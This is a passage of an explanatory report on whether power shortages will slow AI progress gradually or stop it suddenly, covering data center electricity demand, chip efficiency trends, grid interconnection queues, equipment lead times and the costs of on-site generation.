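# Will energy limits slow AI progress gradually or stop it suddenly?

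## What would it mean for power to slow AI progress, or to stop it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centers, large buildings full of servers that have their own cooling and need a large, steady supply of electricity. Developers have made their models more capable largely by using more of these chips. As a result, the power that data centers require has roughly doubled every year, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). By comparison, world electricity demand rose by 3% in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (Infobae, 2026).

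Those two rates cannot both continue forever. Electricity may eventually become the binding constraint on AI, meaning that a shortage of it limits the pace of progress and more chips or money would not help. Progress might then slow gradually or stop suddenly. People who disagree about which is more likely often have different events in mind, and some are using different units.

### From a gigawatt to a better model

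Power is the rate at which a site can draw electricity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Energy is the total it draws over a period, usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh) for whole countries. A data center that draws 1 GW through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that this is enough for around a million American homes. It is about 0.03% of the 28,600 TWh of electricity the world used in 2025.

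AI still uses little of the world's energy. All data centers, including the many that have nothing to do with AI, use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), though the demand is very concentrated geographically. Developers struggle to get power, meaning a certain number of gigawatts at a particular place by a particular date, and they often wait a long time for a grid connection. A region can generate plenty of energy over a year and still have no spare power on a hot evening.

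Power figures for data centers can refer to IT power, which is the capacity available to the servers, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. When a company announces a "gigawatt campus", it often means facility power, and often the size it hopes to reach years later, so two sources can give very different figures for the same site.

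Less than half of the electricity entering the building reaches the AI chips. The rest powers other parts of the servers, networking and cooling. Training a recent leading model takes the chips around 10^26 calculations. Ostrovsky notes that companies use many times as much computing for experiments, dead ends and models they never release as for the final training run. A developer's research compute includes experiments, automated research and training. The remaining computing goes to inference, which means running finished models for customers. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI's power was split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference.

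Researchers have found that models improve as training compute grows, following regular patterns (the "scaling laws") that have held over many orders of magnitude. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that models also do better on hard problems when they can use more computing while they answer. They think progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, with energy as one possible cause, but they find it just as plausible that progress will continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

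A 10% cut in power need not mean a 10% cut in progress, because newer chips do more calculations per watt, better algorithms reach the same result with less computing, and a company short of electricity can move chips from its customers to its researchers. AI's power use can also stop growing for reasons unrelated to electricity, so a halt would not prove that power had run short. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026 lists advanced chip packaging and memory chips among the bottlenecks, along with power equipment. If memory chips run short, growth in AI's power use will slow even while there is electricity to spare.

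### Slower growth, no growth, and loss

In a gradual slowdown, power for AI keeps growing, but more slowly than before, so computing capacity grows more slowly too. In a plateau, power stops growing but nobody loses any, and newer chips still add computing capacity within the same power. In a sudden halt, within months, new power stops arriving across most of the industry or a large part of the running capacity is lost.

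Some made-up arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Take an industry with 30 GW that has been doubling every year.

| Power for AI, in GW | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling continues | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Gradual slowdown: 30 GW more each year | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Plateau after year 1 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Sudden halt in year 2, with a third of capacity lost | 30 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

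In the gradual slowdown, builders add the same number of gigawatts each year. The growth rate falls from 100% to 50% and then to 33%, but after three years the industry has four times the power it started with. A falling growth rate is poor evidence that a stop is near, because the rate falls whenever exponential growth gives way to slower growth, even if capacity keeps rising.

Growth levels off in both the plateau and the milder form of sudden halt, but developers get more warning of a plateau. If growth fades over several years, they have time to order more efficient chips, move work between sites and rewrite their plans. If it stops within months, they may already have bought chips for buildings that will have no electricity.

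Losing capacity that is already running is different, because better hardware cannot make up for it in time. Chips improve by something like 40% a year in computing per watt, but operators benefit only as they replace the chips they have. If they lose a third of their power in a month, they lose roughly a third of their computing, or somewhat less if they can choose to switch off their oldest chips.

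### Whose power, and for how long

A claim that power "will stop AI" should also specify whether it means a single site, a company or the whole industry. Epoch's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Adding overhead gives perhaps 1.2 GW, equal to about 4% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Losing that site would hurt Anthropic badly but barely affect the industry as a whole. A site's power limit also doesn't necessarily cap the size of a training run, because a run can be split across sites. Google DeepMind has trained its Gemini models across data centers in several metropolitan areas.

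Regions are harder to replace than sites, and how much harder depends heavily on the region. If one American county stops approving data centers, developers can look elsewhere, but a stop across the United States would be far more serious because the country probably holds about half of the world's AI capacity. China, the United States and the European Union together have 80% of all data center capacity, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

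A single company's power supply can also grow faster or slower than the industry's. Epoch AI finds that the top AI developers do not use much of the world's AI computing today, and that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. If total power for AI stopped growing tomorrow, a well-funded developer could keep expanding for some time by outbidding other users for existing capacity. Progress at the frontier could therefore continue after the industry stops growing. One developer could also run short of power while its rivals grow.

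Whether a power shortage delays AI progress or ends it depends partly on how long the shortage lasts. A storm that shuts a site for three days delays a training run by about three days, plus the time to restart it. If capacity has been doubling every year, and no new power arrives anywhere for a year before doubling resumes at the old pace, the industry will run one year late from then on, with half the capacity it would otherwise have had at any given date. That is a large loss, but it is still a delay. Power would end AI progress only if the stop lasted and the slack in the rest of the chain from power to AI progress ran out.

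### How much power AI uses now

The most useful single figure for AI's power needs is about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand of around 31 GW. To get it, Epoch AI counts the AI chips that the five largest manufacturers have sold since 2022, multiplies each type by its maximum rated power, and multiplies again by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The result is what all those chips would need if they ran at full power at the same time. Actual draw is lower because some chips are in warehouses or half-finished buildings, and those in service do not always run at full load. Nobody outside the companies knows well how much lower it is. Ostrovsky, writing in July 2026, says only "tens of gigawatts".

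According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the IEA estimates in its World Energy Outlook 2026 that the world's data centers have a capacity of 120 GW and will add another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI. The agency also tracks 93 large purpose-built AI sites by satellite. Their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete. The 17 GW is consistent with Epoch's 30 GW, because many AI chips run in smaller or older data centers outside the 93.

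Capacity and use are far apart here as well. Data centers of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, by the IEA estimate in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Spread over the year, that is an average of 55 GW, less than half of the 120 GW now standing. (Some of the 120 GW opened after 2025, so the true ratio is a bit higher.)

The power capacity of the largest single site is a convenient gauge of the speed of growth. In August 2024 the record was 237 MW of IT power, at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska. By June 2026 it was 946 MW, at xAI's Colossus 2 in the Memphis area. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the six records in that period and found that the record doubles every ten months, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. Six records are a small sample, and two of them came from expansions of the New Carlisle site when it already held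 the record.

The planned sites on that chart give mixed evidence of a slowdown. The expansions due by early 2027 roughly keep to the trend. Three sites due in 2028 would each set a new record, but with only about half the power the trend predicts. A line fitted to the planned sites alone doubles about every 20 months, which would be a clear case of gradual slowdown, at least for the largest site. Epoch treats this as weak evidence at most, because construction dates move and its estimate for any one site can easily be off by a factor of 1.4.

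### Chips improve by about 40% a year

Computing capacity grows faster than power because chips are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing at a single site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. Computing therefore grows about 3.3 times a year and power about 2.3 times, which implies that computing per unit of power grows about 1.4 times a year. OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern, with its power tripling each year and its computing growing about fourfold.

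Direct measurements of the chips give roughly similar results. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, reports that computing per watt rose 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips (confidence interval 30% to 60%) and 26% a year across a broader set of 47. Nvidia's B200 is at the lower end. It is 62% more efficient than the H100 of two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year, and draws 42% more power per chip. Efficiency gains have so far gone into more computing, and total electricity use has kept rising.

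Computing would therefore keep growing even if power stopped growing, though probably not by the full 40% at first. In a fleet that has just doubled, half of the power feeds chips less than a year old, and their owners would have to scrap nearly new hardware to make room for better chips.

### What developers would need by 2030

EPRI and Epoch forecast the power needed for the largest training run from three trends. A run needs more power if it involves more computing, and less if the chips are more efficient or if the developer spreads the work over more days. In yearly growth factors:

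$$\text{power growth} = \frac{\text{training compute growth}}{\text{run length growth} \times \text{efficiency growth}}$$

In round historical numbers, training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year, while runs get 26% longer and chips get 40% more efficient. Power therefore grows by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.27, each year, which is close to the observed trend. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing 22 MW, and two years later xAI trained Grok 3 at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW.

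For the years to 2030, EPRI and Epoch keep compute growth at 4.2 times a year. They raise annual efficiency growth to between 33% and 52%, with the upper figure allowing for a switch to less precise number formats that use less energy per calculation. More importantly, they expect run length to grow by only 10 to 20% a year. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a developer whose run took much longer than 14 months would lose to a rival that started later with better chips and algorithms. Because longer runs will provide less of the growth in compute, the power of clusters must grow faster, with a central estimate of 2.6 times a year and a range of 2.2 to 2.9. The largest run would then go from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030. The largest power plant in the United States can generate around 7 GW.

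The upper half of that range is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that developers will respond to the limit on run length by building bigger clusters. As EPRI acknowledges, they might accept slower growth in compute instead. In August 2026, Dror Poleg's public dashboard of Epoch's model data still put the largest known run at just over 100 MW, when the forecast would imply more than 300 MW. But this does not settle whether the forecast is too high, because developers disclose little about their newest models and the estimates trail the training runs by months.

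The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how a power shortage would affect compute growth. If power stays flat while chips improve by 40% a year and runs lengthen by 15% a year, compute for the largest run still grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. That is much slower than a factor of 4, but still substantial growth.

EPRI and Epoch expected AI as a whole to need more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, including more than 50 GW in the United States. They started from 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and assumed growth of 60 to 70% a year based on chip deliveries, investment plans and industry estimates. That starting point now looks low, since Epoch counted 30 GW at the end of 2025. Ostrovsky's more recent extrapolation for the United States is 100 GW.

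All of these are forecasts of demand. EPRI and Epoch did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the electricity, and they doubted that the high end was feasible. The IEA does allow for bottlenecks, and it forecasts noticeably slower growth. Suppose that AI accounts for 30 to 60 GW of today's data center capacity. Adding the IEA's 90 GW by 2030 then means growth of roughly 25 to 40% a year, whereas power for AI has lately been doubling every year. On these definitions, the IEA's main scenario is already a gradual slowdown, though chip shortages account for part of it. With chips improving at 40% a year, computing capacity in that scenario would still grow by 75 to 95% a year, compared with a tripling in 2025.

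## Where does electricity for AI run short?

Meeting the demand forecast for 2030 depends largely on how soon data centers get grid connections and whether the grid has enough power plants that can run during the few hours of peak demand.

### Enough over the year, too little at the peak

Engineers size a grid for its busiest hours because operators can store only a little electricity, so plants and lines must meet demand as it arises, even on the hottest afternoon or the coldest morning. Much of that equipment sits idle for the rest of the year. In 2024, 42% of the capacity of ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, went unused for half the time, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

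A data center that runs day and night adds its full load to the peak. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Grid to Chip* that grid operators generally compare the spare capacity of their lines and substations with the customer's maximum draw at the annual peak. A site can fail this test even if the lines could carry its load in almost every hour of the year, unless the operator takes into account a promise to use less at the peak.

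Annual totals also hide how little some new plants contribute at those hours. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a think-tank paper with data up to early 2025, puts the rated output of all US power plants at 1,318 GW, which is 172 GW more than in 2010. But PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, credits a solar farm with only 13% of its rated output when it plans for the peak. Onshore wind gets 34%, gas 78%, coal 84% and nuclear 95%. CSIS applied these ratings to the whole country and found that capacity at the peak had not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk, as wind and solar took the place of coal. In 2024 American developers installed a record 30 GW of solar and 5 GW of wind. By PJM's ratings, those 35 GW add less than 6 GW at the peak. (CSIS calls its adjustment rough, since every region rates plants differently.)

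Power must also reach the place where it is needed. When a transmission line is full, cheap plants on the far side sit idle and the grid operator pays more expensive local plants to run. Works in Progress puts the extra cost of such inefficiencies in the United States at $11.5 billion in 2023. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, and the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines rather than wait for more grid power.

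Works in Progress concludes that America has enough electricity for its data centers and that the only problem is delivering it. CSIS says the country has effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs another gigawatt of power plants in the same region. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Works in Progress refers to the many hours when plants stand idle and CSIS to the few hours when they don't.

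### From application to first power

The owner of a planned 300 MW data center in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, might want power within one or two years of requesting it. Obikwelu describes this as a common request in *The New Large-Load Compact*. Song and colleagues estimate that a data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, but that the grid work takes 5 to 10 years.

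A data center's owner applies to Dominion Energy, the local utility, whose engineers do a connection study to find which lines the new load would strain. Virginia Mercury's *New state law mandates review of Dominion’s load forecasting* reports that Dominion takes up requests above 100 MW in batches of about ten, with a cap of 300 MW per project. Projects totalling 25 GW have a connection date. Another 75 GW have none, and at no more than 3 GW a batch, they would fill 25 batches. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group that opposes the method, says clearing the queue can take up to 15 years.

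The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, believes that grid operators can finish a large customer's connection study in 60 to 90 days, according to National Law Review's *FERC “Show Cause Orders” Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026). In June 2026 it ordered six operators to defend their rules or propose better ones. PJM replied on 16 November with a plan to study new power plants and new large customers together, which PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) says would take one year instead of two. But PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The first results are therefore unlikely to arrive before the end of 2028.

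Developers can do little to speed up this stage by paying more, because grid operators have mostly handled connection requests in order of arrival and charged almost nothing for a place in the queue. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster track, so that developers with urgent, solid projects could pay to go ahead.

**Grid upgrades.** If the study finds overloads, the utility has to build lines or substations before it can offer full service. Securing land and materials and analysing the economic and environmental effects take up most of the 5 to 10 years. CSIS estimated the total wait in Northern Virginia at up to seven years. Even if a developer pays for the upgrade, there may still be a dispute over the route.

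**Transformers and switchgear.** A large site needs transformers to step the voltage down and switchgear to isolate faults. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that the current average wait for a large transformer is about 128 weeks and that manufacturers have already committed most of their switchgear. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the 128-week figure comes from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025. Wood Mackenzie had earlier reported 78 weeks at the start of 2022 and 127 at the end of 2023, so the average wait grew by almost a year over those two years and barely changed between then and the 2025 survey.

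The wait for the largest transformers has kept growing. The Next Web reports three to five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before the boom, and pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts who say up to four years. Demand for the transformers that connect power plants rose 274% between 2019 and 2025. Utilities now order early to get ahead of one another, according to POWER Magazine. This helps the utility that orders early, but it delays another buyer until manufacturers expand their factories.

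The region also needs power plants to serve the new load. Gas is the usual choice, and *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the lead time for a new gas turbine at five to seven years. CSIS says construction can take as little as a year, so most of the wait is for the turbine. Manufacturers could in principle shorten that wait by expanding, since American companies installed more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005.

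High prices should encourage companies to build power plants, but Crosier and colleagues explain why this may not happen quickly enough. In their model, when a company that already owns plants completes another, the extra supply lowers the market price, so the company earns less on all of its plants. Beyond some point this loss outweighs the gain from a new plant, and the company stops building even though demand is still growing. PJM's July 2026 auction, which pays plants in advance to be available at peak demand, is at least consistent with this. It reached the maximum price its rules allow but attracted only about 525 MW of new resources.

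PJM has also opened a fast track for power plants of at least 250 MW that can start operating within three years. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* that PJM will accept up to ten requests a year for two years. Because turbines take five years or more to arrive, a gas developer would need to have ordered one already to meet the three-year deadline.

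CSIS considers the supply of American gas a nonissue, since production was booming and prices were low when it wrote. Delivering the gas is harder, because plants must be near a pipeline and sometimes can't get fuel during winter storms. Permitting varies more than any other stage. Crosier and colleagues say that local opposition and permit disputes can delay wind and solar projects for years, and Song and colleagues mention a utility authority near Detroit that suspended one data center's water supply for 12 months.

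Transmission planners are also scarce. In Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026), an executive at Pacific Gas and Electric, which serves Northern California, says that the company cannot hire them fast enough and that too few people anywhere have the skill. A utility can hire planners away from other utilities, but training new ones takes time.

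| Stage | Lead time | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connection study | Two years at PJM, longer with Dominion's queue | Hardly |
| Grid upgrades | 5–10 years | A little |
| Large transformers | About 2.5 years on average, 3–5 for the biggest | For one buyer, at another's expense |
| Gas turbines | 5–7 years | For one buyer, at another's expense |
| Fuel | Short beside a pipeline with room to spare | Yes, by choosing the site |
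| Permits | Months to years | Rarely |
| Planners and engineers | No general figure | Partly, by hiring from others |

Some of this work can happen at the same time, so adding up the rows would overstate the total time. A developer with its own power plant can start before the grid is ready, but it still has to wait for turbines alongside other buyers.

### What the 55-month wait measures

Works in Progress writes that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for interconnection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, and presents this as evidence of a backlog in connection studies. The primary source is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual survey of the interconnection queues of nearly all US grid operators. In the 2025 edition, *Queued Up*, Rand, Manderlink and colleagues report a median of 55 months, but for plants completed in 2024. The 2024 edition gives nearly five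 years for plants completed in 2023. Rand and colleagues (2025) also report 22 months for 2008 and less than two years for 2000 to 2007, which is compatible with the figure for 2005. Waits did increase, and the one-year error in dating the 55-month figure makes little difference to that conclusion.

The 55 months run from the developer's application to the day the plant starts commercial operation, so they cover construction, permits and the search for a buyer as well as the connection study. The study ends when the developer and the grid operator sign a connection agreement. Works in Progress gives a median of 34 months from application to agreement, for agreements signed in 2023. Rand and colleagues found that plants completed in 2024 took a median of 35 months from agreement to operation. (The two medians don't sum to 55 because they come from different sets of plants.) Faster studies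 would shorten the wait, but much of it comes after the study ends.

Texas had 55% of the plants in the 2024 sample and generally connects plants faster than other regions, so the typical wait elsewhere was probably longer. The survey also covers only power plants. Data centers wait in separate queues, so the 55-month wait is a better guide to how soon new supply will arrive than to how soon a data center will be connected.

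The wait may have started to shorten. The American Public Power Association, summarising the laboratory's July 2026 edition, reports a wait of more than five years for plants completed in 2025. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, the company that collects the laboratory's data, gives 4.8 years for plants completed in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 in 2025. Half a year of completions is limited evidence, but developers who give up are also withdrawing sooner, after a median of 21 months rather than 35, which leaves more room for other projects.

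### Requests for data centers that nobody will build

By August 2026 developers had asked American utilities to connect 1,066 GW of data centers, equal to about 83% of the capacity of the country's large power plants. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* reports that Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28% of the requested capacity. That is still roughly 300 GW, three times what AI in the United States will need by 2030 according to Ostrovsky's extrapolation. A good part of the 300 GW must be for much later dates or for data centers that will never be built.

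Developers file duplicate requests because they don't know which utility can serve them first. A place in the queue costs little, so it makes sense to apply in several territories and withdraw the requests they don't need. Other applicants don't plan to build a data center. POWER Magazine's *Phantom Data Centers Didn't Break the Power Grid*, a commentary by an executive at a data center company, describes land brokers and shell companies that take a place in the queue hoping to sell the site once it has power.

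Suppose one developer files the same 300 MW project with three utilities, which together reserve 900 MW of capacity on their lines. The next applicant has land, money and a customer, but its study treats the lines as full and finds that an expensive upgrade is needed. When the first developer picks a site and withdraws its other two requests, engineers at those utilities have to redo the studies for everyone behind it. Works in Progress describes an extreme case among power plants, in which a restudy raised a wind farm's share of upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. This uncertainty gives developers another reason to file several requests.

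Power plant developers may still withdraw after signing agreements. Rand and colleagues found that 36% of the agreements developers signed between 2000 and 2021 had ended in withdrawal by the end of 2024.

Requiring developers to put up money for a place in line for power seems to deter speculative requests. After Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began to require collateral, the data center load it considered highly probable fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW in half a year, TechRadar reports. Some of the lost 7 GW may have been for real projects whose developers could not finance the collateral. FERC has proposed deposits and disclosure rules for the same purpose, according to RMI, an energy research group.

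### Virginia, Texas, Europe and China

Waits differ a great deal between places that buy equipment from the same manufacturers. Song and colleagues compile the time from planning to connection for the main data center markets:

| Market | Years |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Tokyo | 10 |
| Frankfurt, London, Virginia | 7 |
| Atlanta | 5 |
| Singapore | 4 |
| Sydney | 3 |
| Dallas | 2.5 |
| Mumbai | 2 |

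The wait in Virginia is four and a half years longer than in Dallas, a gap that a shortage of transformers cannot explain. It is partly because Virginia already hosts 11.3 GW of data centers, against 1.8 GW in Dallas, and has used up more of its network's capacity. Connection rules also contribute to the gap. Texas lets a power plant connect before the utility has reinforced the lines, provided the operator cuts its output when the lines are full. Other US grids offer something similar, but a plant that accepts it loses the payments for being available at the peak, and few developers accept.

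The Texan advantage may not last. Walton (2026) reports that ERCOT must audit about 300 large data center proposals before it resumes connecting such customers, and that it intends to finish the audit by 10 December 2026. In PJM's region the obstacle is sometimes legal rather than a shortage of equipment. PJM wanted to be able to curtail large customers that bring no new generation, but in October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026).

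Europe has longer waits for grid connections than the United States, even though it adds more generation. Industry associations counted roughly 65 GW of new solar and 13 GW of new wind in the European Union in 2024, about twice the American total of 35 GW. But new plants do not relieve a full substation, and Amsterdam has paused new data centers for lack of grid capacity. Song and colleagues found that Denmark and the Netherlands had stopped accepting new connection applications. Since January 2026, Dutch rules have given housing, hospitals, schools and defense priority over other customers. Ireland has reopened its queue but requires larger data centers to provide generation on site or nearby.

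China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. According to government figures, it added about 277 GW of solar and 80 GW of wind in 2024, ten times the American additions, in a power system a little over twice the size. Solar panels average well below their rated output, in China as elsewhere, but the comparison still shows that the United States could physically build much faster than it does. China's state-owned companies build the long-distance lines as well as many of the plants, so they avoid much of the bargaining between developers, utilities and states that American projects involve. Chips probably hold back Chinese AI developers more than electricity does, because US export controls restrict their access to the best ones.

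The factory backlog for turbines and large transformers is a physical limit, at least until manufacturers expand, and so is the time it takes to construct a power line. The order of the queue, the peak-hour test and the division of authority between FERC and the states are institutional limits. Governments could change those within months, though American regulators have so far needed years.

### Is power the binding constraint?

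In early 2025, CSIS called power the binding constraint on American AI and wrote that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already owned, though it did not say how many chips were idle. Capacity at the large AI sites that the IEA tracks has kept growing fast since then, so a power shortage may have slowed construction but did not stop it.

Several 2026 sources agree with CSIS. Works in Progress calls electricity the primary bottleneck, and Song and colleagues write that energy and grid connections are the main limit on new AI data centers. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* goes further and treats chips as something developers can simply buy. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh is less certain that power ranks first, calling it "probably the number one, if not top five" bottleneck for American data centers (Osmonbekov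 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*).

The IEA and Bengio and colleagues treat power as one of several bottlenecks, which for the IEA also include memory chips and chip packaging. In Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026), Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at Berkeley, says he thinks requests to connect data centers to the grid greatly exaggerate demand, but that utilities still cannot get enough equipment to meet the real demand soon.

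Most of those who consider power the main limit work on grids or energy, and none of them compares it with memory or packaging. They do make a good case that the price of electricity isn't what limits developers. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 GW. At $30 per megawatt-hour, roughly the Texas wholesale price that Crosier and colleagues use, a year of electricity would cost about $315 million, less than 1% of the cost of the campus. Such a developer can pay several times the normal price for electricity to start a year earlier. Finance limits smaller companies more, particularly where a utility requires collateral or, as in Ohio, a 12-year contract before it builds anything.

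Power therefore seems to limit how fast new sites can open in Northern Virginia and much of Europe. The evidence that it limits AI capacity worldwide is weaker, and memory or chip packaging may be just as scarce. If chipmakers caught up with their orders, data centers that already have power would fill sooner, but the 300 MW site in Virginia would still be waiting for its connection.

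## Why might power shortages only slow AI down?

Instead of waiting for the grid, the owner of the 300 MW site in Virginia can put gas turbines next to the building, build in Texas, or promise the utility to use less power on the hottest afternoons. These options take time, and they cost more than an ordinary connection or supply less power. But if enough developers can use them, a shortage of grid connections will make AI's growth slower and more expensive without ending it.

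Some researchers think power will hardly slow AI. Epoch AI makes the fullest case for this in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). Epoch assumes that AI in the United States will need about 100 GW by 2030 and concludes that power shortages will probably delay data centers by months rather than years.

American power supply has barely grown for decades, probably because Americans didn't want much more electricity. Many people compare that record with China's soaring supply and conclude that shortages will do more than slow AI down. But Epoch points out that American electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, have barely moved in twenty years, and they should have risen if builders had failed to keep up with demand. Meeting AI's demand would take growth of 2 to 3% a year, which the United States last managed around the 1980s. Flat prices don't prove that it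 could do so again, and the lead times for turbines and transformers suggest that manufacturers are not ready to supply growth at that speed.

### Chips cost far more than electricity

Epoch's main argument is about money. Electricity for a 1 GW site running at full load all year costs $0.44 billion at $50 per megawatt-hour and $1.31 billion at $150.

Building and equipping the site costs much more than powering it. In June 2026 the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a 1 GW data center with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems would cost $47 billion. According to 許, in *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*, Bernstein puts depreciation at $7.9 billion a year over six years. Tripling the price of electricity from $50 to $150 per megawatt-hour would raise the yearly cost of depreciation and electricity by roughly a tenth, from about $8.3 billion to $9.2 billion.

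Other estimates of the capital cost vary widely. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate of $30 billion for a 1 GW site near Abilene, while Epoch AI has put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. In June 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said $50–60 billion and predicted that this would soon reach $80–100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una 'fábrica de IA'?* (2026). In October he said $50 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Even at the lowest of these estimates, spread over the same six years, tripling the electricity price adds only 16% to the yearly cost.

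Suppose the chips have arrived but the site has no power. Depreciation costs the owner about $660 million for every month of waiting. Paying an extra $100 per MWh for power would cost about $73 million a month, so one idle month costs as much as nine months of that premium. Ten years of the premium would cost $8.8 billion, about as much as 13 idle months. This fits CSIS's finding that developers care far more about when they get power than about its price.

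Land prices show the same preference. Exame cites the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, which found that land with available power in the main American markets had become 51% more expensive in a year. But outbidding a rival for such land doesn't increase the region's power supply.

### How much is an earlier start worth?

Few developers would buy $30 billion of hardware and leave it unused. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general way to value early power. It models a training site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a peak load of 131 MW at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. At each location, it compares four ways to power the site: a grid connection, on-site gas turbines with diesel backup, and two designs with solar panels and batteries.

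One of the solar designs converts the panels' direct current (DC) to alternating current, as the grid requires. The other keeps it as DC all the way to the servers, which avoids the cost of inverters and some energy losses, and makes electricity 18% cheaper on average. Each off-grid design had to meet the site's full load in at least 99% of the hours in a year.

For each option, Newkirk and colleagues added up the cost of construction and operation, plus the rent that the chips could have earned before the site opened:

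$$\text{adjusted cost per kWh} = \frac{\text{construction} + \text{operation} + \text{rent lost while waiting}}{\text{electricity delivered}}$$

They discount both the costs and the electricity by 7% a year. They set the rent at the H100's market price of $2.40 an hour, so a year's delay costs this site $2.1 billion. That is more than thirty times the site's yearly electricity bill at Houston's grid price of 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). They assume solar takes two years to build, gas takes four, and a grid connection takes between two and a half and five, depending on the state.

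Without the lost rent, the grid is the cheapest option in most places. With it included, DC solar is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%, while gas almost never is. If a gas plant takes three years instead of four, gas is cheapest in 35% of locations, mostly in cloudy regions with slow grids, and solar is still cheapest in a little over 55%.

These percentages rest on the questionable assumption that the developer loses the full rent for every hour before opening, as if it already owned the chips and they stood idle. A developer that times its orders well avoids the cost of owning the chips while it waits. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* gives a yearly cost of $10.8 million per MW of servers for an earlier model with H100s, or about $1.30 an hour for each chip. Subtracting that from the rent leaves a loss of only about $1.10 an hour from waiting. Newkirk and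 colleagues found that in the median location, DC solar beats the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61. By this rough estimate, the grid would be the better choice in more than half of the country.

An AI company may value its computing well above the rental price. Huang claims that a 1 GW site can bring in about $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay would postpone $10 billion of revenue. However, he sells the equipment, and revenue is not profit.

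Starting sooner is worth a lot even with the lower figure. A profit of $1.10 per chip-hour comes to about $840 for each MWh the site uses, or roughly $7 billion a year for 1 GW. A developer could pay several times the normal price of electricity for a year or two and still profit. The comparison with off-grid solar involves paying such a premium for 25 years, which is harder to justify. Developers usually use off-grid power only until their grid connection is ready.

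### Gas turbines on site

Most on-site generation so far has used gas. According to Epoch's December essay, gas powers OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. xAI has imported a power plant from overseas.

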